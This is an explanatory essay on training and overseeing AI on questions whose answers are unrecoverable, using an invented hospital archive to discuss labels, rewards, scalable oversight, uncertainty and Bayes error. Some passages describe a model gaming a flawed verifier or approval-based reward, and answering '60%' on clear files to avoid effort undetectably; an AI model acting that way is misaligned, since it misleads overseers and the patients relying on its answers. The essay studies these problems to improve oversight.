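# Overseeing AI on questions whose answers cannot be known

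## What supervision needs, and what happens when there is no answer to check against

Developers train an AI model largely by giving it questions, comparing its answers with ones they take to be correct, and adjusting the model so that its next answers come closer. They test the finished model by making the same comparison on questions it has not seen before. Researchers call the correct answer the ground truth. Somebody can supply it for many questions, but the answers to others cannot be known because the evidence is gone, the outcome depended on chance, or there was never a fact to find. Overseeing AI on those questions means training and checking a model when neither a human nor another model can supply the correct answer.

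In an invented example, a hospital has files on 1,000 patients, each of whom had one of two infections, A or B. It wants an AI model to read every file and say which infection the patient had. Tissue samples would have settled the question, but the hospital destroyed them years ago. In 700 of the files, the written record is enough for a careful reader to identify the right infection. The other 300 fit both infections equally well. Of patients with files like those 300, 60% had A. The example assumes this 60% is known; it might come from another hospital that tested similar patients while it still had their tissue. So roughly 180 of the 300 had A and 120 had B, but nobody will ever learn which patients had which infection.

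### Labels and rewards

The simplest kind of training needs a label, meaning the correct answer, for every example. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual requirement as a dataset D = {(xᵢ, yᵢ*)}, in which each input xᵢ is paired with its correct output yᵢ*. Training makes the model more likely to give yᵢ* when it receives xᵢ. A physician with enough time can label the 700 clear files. The other 300 are left unlabelled or, worse, somebody labels them without knowing the answer.

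Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is based on which answers people preferred when they compared them. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring, for instance by running the model's code against a set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of these methods, represents the program's score as a signal v(x, y), usually just 0 or 1, for an answer y to a question x. It treats the two methods as complements, with automatic checks for work like mathematics and coding and human preferences for work that is subjective or depends on context. The 300 files fit neither category well, because no program can check which infection a patient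 had, but the answer is still a matter of fact rather than preference.

Human preferences will still produce a score for those files, which is dangerous because the score may not reflect correctness. Suppose the physician who compares answers prefers ones that confidently name an infection. The model then learns to give answers the physician likes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when human judgement is systematically flawed on a task, approval does not indicate correctness, and training for approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

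The hospital could not tell from the training run alone that something had gone wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses training against a checker that accepts some wrong answers. It works out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, and shows that the observations available during training are generally not enough to detect the accepted errors. The paper's remedy is to add a separate source of information, audits that establish whether answers were correct. In its experiments, even partial auditing reduced the accepted errors and increased correctness. The hospital can audit any of the 700 files by having someone read it properly, but it has no way to audit any verdict of "A" or "B" on the 300.

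Weaker checks are still possible when the answer is unknown. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses checks that test only necessary conditions, such as whether an output follows the required format or whether its intermediate claims are consistent. Such a check can reject an answer that cites a blood test missing from the file, but it passes both "A" and "B" if each is well formatted and consistent. The paper still assumes that every answer has a correctness value, r*(x, y), equal to 0 or 1, which nobody observes during training. That assumption is true of the archive, since each patient had one infection or the other, but it doesn't help the supervisor judge the answers.

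### Scalable oversight

Supervisors usually run out of time or skill long before they run out of evidence. A physician can label 700 files but not 70 million, and a model may come to read files better than any physician. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks where people cannot reliably judge the output unaided. Its emphasis has shifted since 2016, when Dario Amodei and co-authors defined the problem as using a limited amount of human oversight effectively, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. They wanted supervision (labels, rewards or critiques) that stays reliable even when the systems do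 outperform them.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, describes three of the main proposals. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a human judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. Recursive reward modelling stacks learned evaluators, each supervised by another, with human judgement at the bottom. Process supervision scores the intermediate steps of reasoning as well as the result. The review finds the evidence for scoring steps strongest in mathematics, where a step often has its own verifiable answer, and notes that open-ended work often lacks such answers. Most of this remains research, and *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

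The proposals all move the judging to where it is easier, but they still need someone to judge. Many break a hard question into smaller ones, have people settle those, and combine the results. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current protocols assume that a single human can give a clear and correct judgement on each piece. They worry about pieces on which experts disagree, but think decomposition remains useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

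The scheme fails at a different point when applied to the archive. The question "Did this patient have A?" can be split into smaller ones, such as whether the file mentions a rash, how high the fever was on the third day, and whether the first drug helped. A human can answer all of these correctly, but for 300 patients the correct answers support "yes" and "no" equally.

Researchers also need known answers to find out whether an oversight method works. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike asked for test tasks that come from the real world, that humans cannot evaluate directly, and that still have "some kind of ground truth or ability to evaluate". Leike called this "the whole problem". Bowman and colleagues work around this with sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts who know the answers grade the outcome. Bowkis and colleagues suggest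 using research problems that people solved too recently for the model to have seen the solutions. These are sensible ways to study hard questions, but they select for questions that have an obtainable answer.

### Three ways of lacking an answer

The phrase "we don't know" covers situations that call for quite different work from a supervisor.

Sometimes the supervisor does not know the right answer, but suitable training can bring it out of the model. Wen and colleagues took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which post the man had written. Five human annotators had an estimated accuracy of 60%. A model trained without any human labels reached 80%, matching the result of training on the true labels. The method searches for a set of labels that do not contradict one another and are mutually predictable, meaning that the model can easily infer each label from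 all the others. It then trains the model on those labels.

The technique can only draw out something that is already in the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the technique did no better than random guessing, because nothing in the model pointed to that private preference. A model that reads one of the 300 files is in a similar position, because the file is all it has on that patient and contains no information about the infection.

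In other cases, nobody knows the answer yet but it could be found. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. As Bowkis and colleagues recall, it took Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to persuade physicists to abandon the idea. A supervisor in 1880 who rewarded an AI for saying the aether existed would have been wrong, but later work could have exposed the mistake.

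People may also know part of an answer without knowing all of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that span several specialisms, so that no single expert can give the right answer. A cardiologist may still be able to say that an illness is not cardiovascular. The paper shows how to combine enough such exclusions into an unbiased estimate of how often a model's top answer is right, without anyone preparing the correct answers. This helps, but it depends on experts whose knowledge bears on the options still open. In the archive, specialists could rule out every disease except A and B, but they could not decide between those two.

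The answers to the 300 files are unrecoverable, meaning that no person or machine, however able, can determine them from the available evidence. A stronger model helps when the evidence is hard to read or reason about, and more research helps when the evidence needed still exists. Neither can identify the infection from a file that fits both possibilities. It takes some care to establish that a file's answer is unrecoverable and not just difficult to find.

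### Credence, calibration, noise and ignorance

Where no definite answer is available there may still be a probability, and a few terms are needed to talk about it.

A credence is the probability someone gives to a statement. A doctor who thinks measles is three times as likely as all other diagnoses combined has a 75% credence that the patient has measles.

Calibration is agreement between such probabilities and what happens. A weather forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it rains on 70% of the days when she announces a 70% chance of rain. A single day is almost no evidence of her calibration, which is a property of many forecasts. Calibrated forecasts can also be unhelpful. If she announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning, she will be calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

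Uncertainty can come from noise (aleatoric uncertainty) or from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). *JUCAL* (2026) describes noise as the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect knowledge of p(y|x), the probability of each answer y given the input x. A gambler who knows the exact odds of a roulette wheel still cannot say where the ball will land. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates ignorance with a gambler who must choose among several wheels without knowing how any of them works. Watching a few thousand spins of each wheel would reduce the gambler's ignorance but not the noise.

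In the archive, if a model puts 90% on A for every undecided file, its error comes from ignorance, and data on similar patients whose tissue was tested would correct it. Once the model has come down to 60%, it has learned all it can from those data, and the remaining uncertainty is noise.

But nothing about the infection was still random by the time a nurse opened the file. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) similarly questions whether a coin toss is pure chance, since someone who measures the coin's physical state can predict the result better than chance. It concludes that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a given model of the situation. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining", and JUCAL acknowledges that measuring additional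 features can reduce supposedly irreducible noise.

For a supervisor, then, whether doubt counts as ignorance or noise depends on what further evidence anyone can still collect. While the samples were in the freezer, a test could have turned each 60% into 0% or 100%, so the doubt counted as ignorance. Now that the samples are gone, the same doubt counts as noise. The literature can be confusing on this point. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in different ways and apply the two terms to more than two concepts.

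### What a good answer can still be

A model given one of the 300 files could answer "A". If it has to name an infection, that is its best choice, though it will be wrong on about 120 of the 300. No reader of the same files could expect to make fewer errors (statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error). But an unqualified "A" on one of these files looks exactly like an unqualified "A" on a file that proves the infection is A.

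Answering "I don't know" avoids that fault but discards information. When planning follow-up care for former patients, it helps to know whether a claim is 60% or 95% likely to be true.

"50%" is tempting, given that the file fits both infections equally well, and it is a mistake. Fit is only one of the two things that determine the probability. The other is how common each infection is among such patients. In odds:

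(60 / 40) × 1 = 1.5

The first factor is the ratio of A to B among patients of this kind. The second is how much better the details of this file fit A than B, and here they fit both equally well. Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60%.

So the best available answer is something like "The probability of A is 60%. The record fits both infections equally well, and 60% of patients with such records had A. A tissue test would settle the question, but the samples no longer exist." This answer gives the credence that the evidence supports and explains why it is no higher. The explanation is useful because people can check much of it, even though nobody can verify which infection the patient had. Anyone can look in the file for an overlooked laboratory result, and the hospital can confirm that it destroyed the tissue.

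At least one developer has published a standard close to this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, acknowledge when it lacks knowledge, and avoid conveying a belief with more or less confidence than it has. The document also treats deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. These are Anthropic's aims, and training may not achieve them.

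The words "or less" matter as much as the rest. On the 700 clear files, "60%, the record does not settle it" is wrong because the record does settle it. A model still has an incentive to give that answer, since doing so avoids reading a long file closely, and a supervisor who sees only the answer cannot tell it from an honest answer of 60% on an undecidable file.

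## Deciding whether an answer is really out of reach

To tell whether an AI's "60%" reflects real uncertainty or a lack of effort, a supervisor has to know which files the record can't settle. The invented archive included that information. A real supervisor starts with questions that nobody has answered, for very different reasons, and can sort them by asking four further questions.

1. Is there a fact to find? If the question is ambiguous, or asks only what someone ought to value, evidence cannot settle it. The supervisor should reword it, or train the model to say which answer goes with which meaning or standard.
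2. Would the evidence be any different if the answer were different? If it would, go to question 4. If it would not, no reader of that evidence can improve on the base rate (60% in the archive), and question 3 comes next.
3. Could anyone collect other evidence? If so, someone should collect it, or at least write down what it is and what it would cost. If not, the answer is unrecoverable, and the model should give a probability and explain why the evidence takes it no further.
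4. Is effort the only obstacle? Then the answer is there to be worked out, and the supervisor needs a better reader, more computing time or one of the methods of scalable oversight. The model can give a probability in the meantime, but the supervisor should keep the question open.

Many files contain a partial clue, which changes how likely an answer is without settling the question. Someone should read the clue properly first, then ask whether other evidence could resolve the remaining doubt.

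### Questions without a fact

Suppose someone asks whether a patient entered the hospital in spring, and the file gives the date as 10 March. In the northern hemisphere, meteorologists count spring from 1 March and astronomers count it from the equinox, around 20 March. No fact about the patient is missing, so the right reply is "yes by the meteorological definition, no by the astronomical one", and a supervisor can check it.

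Normative questions take a little more work to break down. "Should the doctors have warned this patient's employer?" depends partly on ordinary facts, such as what the law required and how many colleagues were at risk. Once those are settled, the remaining question is how much weight privacy deserves against other people's safety. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact about that, and the supervisor doesn't need to resolve their dispute to see that patient files can't settle it.

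The argument for giving such questions a credence of 50% assumes that either the statement or its denial is true. On that assumption, their probabilities add up to 100%, and since nothing favours either, each gets half. If neither is true, a ticket that pays £1 if "yes" is true will never pay, so 50p is too much for it. Calibration can't support the 50% either, because there are no outcomes to compare it with. The figure also depends on the wording. If the options for an illness are "severe" and "not severe", the same reasoning gives "severe" 50%, but if they are "mild", "moderate" and "severe", it gives "severe" 33%.

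The practical objection is that "50%" misleads readers into thinking some discovery would push the figure towards 0 or 100%, and a conscientious reader may go looking for it.

There is often a related question for which 50% is a fine answer, such as whether the person asking meant the meteorological spring, because that is a fact about the person. A model may also be unsure whether a question has a factual answer at all. If it assigns a 60% probability to there being none, and a 70% probability to "yes" if there is one, it can report all three possibilities: 60% no factual answer, 28% yes and 12% no.

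### Two worlds that leave the same file

Even when a question has a factual answer, the available evidence may not be enough to determine it. Suppose a patient had either condition A or condition B, and exactly the same file would have reached the archive either way. Someone who has only that file cannot work out which condition the patient had.

Let P_A(e) be the probability that a patient with A leaves the file e, and P_B(e) the same for B. The file leaves the answer open whenever both probabilities are above zero. It gives no evidence for either A or B when they are equal, as they are for the 300 files. Perfect knowledge of the laws of nature would not change this. Sober and Steel point out in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2013) that even in a deterministic world, two different pasts can lead to the same present, in which case even knowing the present perfectly does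 not reveal which past happened.

Evidence can fall anywhere between useless and conclusive. Sober and Steel describe a trace that one past state produces with probability 0.96 and the other with probability 0.02. Finding the trace favours the first state by 48 to 1, far above the 8 to 1 ratio that they borrow as a convention for strong evidence. But if the first state had a prior probability of one in a thousand, its probability after the discovery is still under 5%.

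A short derivation gives the best that any reader can do. Whatever goes on inside the reader, its policy comes down to a set S of files on which it answers "A", while it answers "B" on the rest. It errs on A patients whose files fall outside S and on B patients whose files fall inside. If the two infections are equally common, the error rate is

½ · [1 − P_A(S)] + ½ · P_B(S) = ½ · [1 − (P_A(S) − P_B(S))].

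A good reader chooses S to make the difference P_A(S) − P_B(S) as large as possible. Statisticians call its largest possible value the total variation distance, TV, between the two distributions of files. So for every reader

error ≥ ½ · (1 − TV),

and a reader who always names the infection under which the file is more probable reaches this minimum.

Suppose the files record only whether the patient had a rash, and that 80% of A patients and 30% of B patients had one. TV is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the minimum error is 25%. A reader achieves it by answering "A" when there was a rash and "B" when there wasn't, which is wrong for 20% of A patients and 30% of B patients. The minimum error would be zero if no file could come from both kinds of patient (TV = 1), and 50%, no better than a coin toss, if both kinds had identical distributions of files (TV = 0).

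When one infection is more common, the reader of indistinguishable files does best by always naming it, and errs at the rate of the rarer one, hence the 120 unavoidable errors on the 300 files. (Fano's inequality sets a similar limit for questions with many possible answers.)

The derivation makes no assumption about who or what does the reading. Nor does it help to have the model summarise the file, reason about it for a week or vote with a thousand copies of itself. Each of those outputs depends on the infection only through the file:

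P(output | A) = Σ P(output | file) · P_A(file), summed over all files.

Replace P_A by P_B and, if the two are equal, nothing changes. The output is exactly as probable under B as under A.

This is a special case of the data processing inequality. Sober and Steel state it in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one learns on average about one quantity by observing another. If a cause affects a result only through an intermediate step, the result carries no more information about the cause than that step does. Processing can make information easier to use, as a good summary does, but it cannot add information about the source.

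However, "evidence" has to include any information the reader already has. A model whose training data included a patient's name and diagnosis has more information than the file contains, even if its supervisor doesn't know that.

### How traces fade

Evidence about the past usually reaches the present through many steps. Suppose a register records whether each patient had infection A or B. Clerks copy it in turn, each from the previous copy, and each swaps A and B in 10% of entries. After n copies, the total variation distance between the distributions of entries for patients originally recorded as A and those originally recorded as B is 0.8ⁿ. If the two infections are equally common, the best possible reader of the latest copy errs 10% of the time after one copy, 34% after five and 45% after ten.

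Sober and Steel give the general result, the Markov chain convergence theorem. It covers systems that move among a finite number of states with fixed probabilities, where each step depends only on the one before, every state is reachable from every other, and the system doesn't run in a strict cycle. In these systems, the mutual information between past and present shrinks towards zero exponentially fast. Whether a particular archive, fossil bed or gene pool meets the theorem's conditions is an empirical question.

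Some processes never erase all information about their starting state. Sober and Steel consider a population with two variants of a trait and no mutation, so a variant that dies out cannot return. If only chance changes the variants' shares and variant A is now at 100%, that outcome is 20 times as probable from a starting share of 100% as from one of 5%, even after unlimited time. At the other extreme, some processes erase all information about their starting state after finitely many steps.

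A lost answer is much easier to recover when some copies branched off early. Sober and Steel note that a hundred living descendants can reveal more about a remote ancestor than two descendants reveal about a recent one, because each descendant provides partly independent evidence. In the clerk example, the best reader is wrong 43% of the time after nine copies in a chain. If all nine copies are instead made directly from the original, a majority vote on each entry is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. A supervisor should therefore look for early duplicates before trying to extract more from the latest version.

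The kind of process also matters. Whales and fish both have fins, but this is weak evidence of shared ancestry because swimming favours fins whatever the ancestor was like. Darwin saw that similarities with no function are better evidence, and Sober and Steel derive a version of this for a single lineage. Similarly, if a hospital's doctors gave every feverish patient the same drug, the prescription is no evidence about the infection, but a nurse's stray remark might be.

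### Can anyone know that a trace is gone?

In 2005 the philosopher Derek Turner predicted that scientists would probably never learn the colours of the dinosaurs. Palaeontologists had known of fossil feathers since 1861, but what they knew of fossilisation suggested that colour information had not survived. At about the same time Jakob Vinther, a graduate student working on the pigment in squid ink, thought of looking in fossils for melanosomes, the tiny bodies that hold pigment in feathers and skin. Vinther told The Scientist that everyone thought the idea was a whim. Vinther and colleagues reported finding melanosomes in fossils in 2008, and by 2010 another team had used their shapes to infer that a small dinosaur, *Sinosauropteryx*, had chestnut to reddish-brown stripes on its tail.

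Carol Cleland's *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (2011) used the episode against Turner. She argues from physics that an event typically leaves many separate traces, far more than anyone needs to infer that it happened. The traces degrade, but that does not mean their information is destroyed, and instruments keep improving. Geologists found the Chicxulub crater, which many link to the end of the dinosaurs, by detecting a disturbance in gravity, although it lies under a kilometre of younger rock. Cleland grants that traces may eventually disappear, but still draws the sweeping conclusion that scientists can never rule out finding decisive evidence for any hypothesis about the past.

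Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, concedes the bet but argues that one success, however dramatic, shows little about how much of the past survives in general, and that each answer raises finer questions that may have no answer. One such question is whether the feathers of *Sinosauropteryx* changed colour as the animal grew. Turner is also confident that nobody will ever know exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid struck, since only a tiny fraction of any species ends up as fossils.

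The more useful part of Turner's paper separates two predictions that the original bet had treated as one. The first is that scientists will not find the answer with existing methods. That would have been right about dinosaur colours, because nobody has ever inferred them with the methods available before 2008. The second, much riskier prediction is that no future method will find it either. Turner thinks it would be too cautious never to make the second prediction, because researchers make it whenever they decide that a question doesn't justify even looking for a new method.

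Cleland's and Turner's claims are easier to reconcile than their dispute suggests, because a discovery can be very improbable even if nobody can rule it out. A supervisor needs only to know how probable it is. For training a model this year, it is enough to bet that existing methods can't find the answer. The hospital can label its 300 files "open on the evidence and tests available in 2026" and record that it checked for duplicate samples at other laboratories, insurers' records, and lasting antibodies in surviving patients. It needs the riskier bet, that future methods will fail too, only if somebody proposes to throw the files away.

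Currie (2020), in *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back*, objects to framing the problem around information lost over geological time, because so much depends on how people generate, curate and manage data. The archive fits this well, since the evidence of the infections was lost when the hospital cleared out a freezer, not through any law of nature.

### More data, or different data

A supervisor who asks for a different kind of evidence may get more of the same kind. Machine learning textbooks encourage people to confuse the two by defining ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) as the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition contradicts the usual way of measuring ignorance.

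The proof uses an invented world that is easiest to picture as two rooms and a hidden switch. A fair coin toss sets the switch up or down. In room 0, the lamp goes on and off at random, regardless of the switch. In room 1, the lamp is on exactly when the switch is up. All the training data come from room 0, and the model has to predict whether the lamp in room 1 is on.

The usual measure splits total uncertainty in two:

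H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D).

Y is the state of the lamp in room 1, J is the switch's setting and D is the training data. H stands for entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. The first term on the right is noise, the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the switch's setting. The second is ignorance, the mutual information between the switch and the lamp.

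The model assigns equal probability to the lamp being on or off, so its total uncertainty is one bit. Knowing the switch's setting would reveal the lamp's state, so noise is zero and the whole bit is ignorance. Observations from room 0 have the same probabilities whichever way the switch is set, so even a million of them would not reduce the uncertainty, while a single look into room 1 would eliminate it.

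The measure and the textbook definition cannot both be right about this uncertainty. The measure classifies all of it as ignorance, but under the definition it must be noise, because more training data never reduces it, even though the noise is zero.

Young considers the reply that nobody takes the definition so literally, and that people only mean that *some* data would reduce the uncertainty. Most researchers probably do mean this. But anyone who makes this reply concedes Young's main point, because they then have to say which data. A good deal of software also follows the definition literally. Some active-learning systems, which choose their own training examples, respond to high ignorance by sampling more from the source they already have, and in the two rooms they could do so forever.

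Young's remedy is to name an acquisition class, the set of plans someone could use to collect more observations. Uncertainty then comes in three kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the sense already given. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data from the same source, while mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away only with data from a different source.

In the archive, the model that put 90% on A for every undecided file had sample-reducible uncertainty. The doubt about each patient's infection was mechanism-reducible until the hospital destroyed the tissue, which removed the one useful test from the acquisition class. On Young's measure, the remaining doubt is still ignorance if we treat the infection as the hidden quantity. But no available plan reduces it, so a supervisor can treat it as noise.

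The theory also quantifies the benefit of looking in the right place. If the lamp in room 1 is wrong 10% of the time, ignorance starts at about 0.53 bits and stays there for any amount of data from room 0, while ten observations from room 1 bring it below 0.01 bits. If the ordinary data include an occasional observation from room 1, say one in 10,000, a thousand ordinary observations still hardly reduce ignorance.

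The usual checks don't detect any of this. The model that assigns 50% to room 1 is perfectly calibrated, and disagreement among several trained models, another common measure of ignorance, can fall to zero while the ignorance remains unchanged. A supervisor has to ask people who know the building what is in the other rooms.

### Unsolved ciphers

The last of the four questions was whether effort is the only obstacle. With ciphers one can sometimes answer it by arithmetic.

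A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet by another, in the same way throughout. There are 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, which is 88.4 bits. Each key turns a secret text into some string of letters, almost always gibberish. A letter could carry 4.7 bits if all strings were equally acceptable, but English is so repetitive that it carries roughly 1.5, leaving 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter. So only a fraction 2^(−3.2r) of all strings of r letters make sense, and the expected number of keys that give a readable text is about

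2^(88.4 − 3.2r).

This falls to one at r = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 27.6 letters. Claude Shannon called this length the unicity distance, and Pommerening notes in *Theoretical Security* that the figure agrees well with experience. With 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key gives readable English is about one in 800 billion.

Now take the five-letter message QXMZR. It could be "house", "bread", "light" or any other word of five different letters. A code-breaker can list the candidates and rank them by how common they are, but no amount of computing will single one out. Messages in a one-time pad, which uses a fresh random key letter for each letter of text, are in that position at any length. Their unicity distance is infinite. (The formula is rough for very short texts, as Pommerening warns, but nothing here depends on its second digit.)

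People's failure to solve a cipher is poor evidence that it belongs with QXMZR. In 1809 one of Napoleon's generals received a coded letter of about two dozen lines on the positions of French and allied troops, and it went unread for more than two centuries. In autumn 2026 Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer who had needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking, solved it in six hours with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). The News International reported in *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) that the model worked from a single blurry reproduction in a French Army journal of 1969, so everything it needed had been in print for 57 years.

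Church said the long delay came about because historians have more important problems, so many such ciphers get no attention. Church thinks AI mostly contributes persistence. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers and checked Church's solution, told AFP that people had used AI to solve most of the list since mid-September.

Unlike any verdict on the 300 files, those solutions were hard to find but are fairly easy to check, because a wrong key hardly ever turns two dozen lines of symbols into coherent military prose. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years for lack of relevant data. A few may be too short to have a unique solution, and others may only be difficult. A long record of failure doesn't show which are which, but comparing the number of letters with the unicity distance of the suspected cipher might.

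AFP also describes a problem that persistence alone could not have solved, because researchers needed a different kind of data, as in Young's second room. The Herculaneum scrolls, carbonised by Vesuvius in 79 AD, are too fragile to unroll, so researchers had to X-ray them. In June 2026 they announced the first complete virtual unrolling of a scroll, a treatise on ethics.

No one has a unicity distance for patient files. The nearest substitute is a trial at the hospital that did test its patients' tissue. If any doctor or model that sees only the written files there can beat the base rate on the ones that look undecidable, on enough patients to rule out luck, then the files do differ between A and B. Failure doesn't prove that the files are indistinguishable, because a better reader might still succeed. A causal explanation of why they would be indistinguishable is stronger evidence than failed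 attempts. For instance, the files might record only symptoms, which both infections cause through the same immune response. Turner had an explanation of that sort too, so some room for error remains.

### The cost of both mistakes

Suppose the supervisor wrongly marks 100 of the 700 clear files as undecidable, and 50 of those patients had B. A model trained to answer "60% A" on those files will favor the wrong infection for 50 people whose infection a careful reader could have identified. It will also learn that it can stop reading early. The mark also discourages people from looking further, and may lead the hospital to decide that the remaining evidence isn't worth storing.

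The opposite mistake is to treat all 300 open files as merely hard. The supervisor then pays for better readers, who cannot help, and eventually somebody fills in the labels. Even if they write "A" every time, about 12% of the archive's labels will be wrong, and they will be in the same format as the 700 correct ones.

Deciding how hard to search before giving up is an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. If a search for duplicate samples costs £3,000 and has a 5% chance of settling all 300 files, it settles 15 on average, at £200 each. The hospital has to decide whether identifying an infection is worth £200.

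The two mistakes also differ in how easily people can undo them. Wrongly calling a question undecidable does limited damage as long as the evidence survives, because someone can reopen the question when a new test or a better reader appears. Guessed labels are harder to undo because, once they are mixed with real ones, nobody can pick them out unless whoever wrote each label also recorded its basis.

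## Estimating the error that nobody can avoid

Suppose a model names the wrong infection for 15% of a hospital's patients. Before paying for a better model, the hospital should find out how much of that 15% a better model could remove. The rest is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach from the given inputs.

Write η(x) for the probability that a patient with file x had A. The best reader names the more probable infection, and so errs with the probability of the other one. Averaging over all files gives the Bayes error:

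β = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))].

In the archive, the smaller probability is zero for the 700 clear files and 0.4 for the 300 undecided ones, so

β = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

A perfect reader would therefore improve on the model by only three percentage points. A real supervisor has to estimate the unavoidable error from probabilities or true answers. When the answers cannot be recovered, these estimates must rely on data from outside the archive, such as data from the other hospital that tested its patients' tissue.

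### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality turns the total uncertainty in the files into a minimum error rate. If the less probable infection has probability p, the uncertainty left after reading a file is its entropy,

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is zero for a clear file and h(0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits for an undecided one. The average over the archive is 0.3 × 0.97 ≈ 0.29 bits per file.

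Now take any reader, with error rate e. Anyone who knows the reader's guess and then learns whether it was wrong also knows the infection, because there are only two. The news "right" or "wrong" carries at most h(e) bits on average, so at most h(e) bits of uncertainty can have remained after the guess. By the data processing inequality, the guess cannot leave less uncertainty than the file did. Hence

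h(e) ≥ 0.29, which gives e ≥ 0.051.

So every reader errs on at least about 5% of files, but the real minimum is 12%. The bound uses only the average entropy, which would be the same in an archive where every file left 5.1% doubt. The best reader would make 51 errors per thousand files in that archive, compared with 120 in this one. The gap arises because entropy rises steeply as doubt increases from zero, then flattens as doubt approaches 50%. A file with 40% doubt has eight times the error of a file with 5% doubt, but only 3.4 times the entropy. The same average entropy therefore means more errors when the doubt is concentrated in a few files.

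With two possible answers, applying Fano's inequality to each file separately makes the bound equal to the Bayes error. Solving h(e) = 0.97 for an undecided file gives e = 0.4, and the average is 12% again. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) applies the inequality in this way. With K possible answers, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes h(e) + e log₂(K − 1), and for K above two the bound is generally lower than the Bayes error, even when each file is treated separately.

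### Averaging the smaller probability

A hard label names one answer, while a soft label gives a probability. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error by putting soft labels cᵢ straight into its definition:

β̂ = (1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ).

Estimating the unavoidable error requires only accurate probabilities for a random sample of cases. Whoever computes the estimate doesn't have to train a model or see the files, which helps when the files are private. A doctor could even report just a "40% chance that my best guess is wrong", without revealing which infection they guessed. With accurate probabilities for 1,000 cases, the estimate is within about 2.1 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time.

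Ishida and colleagues tried the method on artificial data, for which they could calculate the true probabilities. Its estimate came close to the Bayes error with few samples, whereas a neural network needed many more for its test error to come close. They also put the network's probabilities into the formula, which underestimated the Bayes error in most of their set-ups because the network was overconfident.

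Accurate probabilities are hard to get, so people often use the share of raters who chose each answer instead. Suppose three physicians label each undecided file, and each independently says "A" with probability 60%. They split two to one 72% of the time, making the smaller share one third, and agree the rest of the time, making it zero. The smaller share therefore averages 0.24 instead of 0.4, which lowers the estimated floor for the archive from 12% to 7.2%. With one physician per file, the estimated floor would always be zero.

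More files don't help, because the error arises within each file. Random noise in a soft label sometimes carries it across 50%, and taking the smaller side then hides part of the doubt. Ishida and colleagues correct for this by using a second piece of information, namely which answer is really more probable in each case. If uᵢ is the share of votes for A, the corrected estimate is

β̂ = (1/n) [Σ (1 − uᵢ) over cases where A is more probable + Σ uᵢ over cases where B is].

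For the undecided files, the corrected average uses the share of votes for B, even where B got most of them, and so recovers the 40%. In experiments with artificial noise, the plain average stayed slightly wrong no matter how many samples it used, while the corrected average did not. But the correction requires someone to identify correctly which answer is more likely for each file. A supervisor who gets this wrong for an undecided file enters 60% instead of 40%.

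Without that knowledge, the remedy is to collect more labels per case. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, show that the resulting error always lowers the estimate and shrinks quickly for cases far from 50%. With 50 independent votes on a 60/40 file, the error is at most 2.4 percentage points, or 0.7 points over the whole archive. For a set of 10,000 images with about 50 votes each, their upper bound is 0.276 percentage points. The earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues was 55.7 points, which is useless because the floor itself cannot exceed 50%.

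All of this assumes that people vote for each answer as often as it is true. Real physicians have no reason to do that. If they all know that 60% of such patients had A and each gives a best guess, they all say "A". The vote is then unanimous, so the estimated floor is zero.

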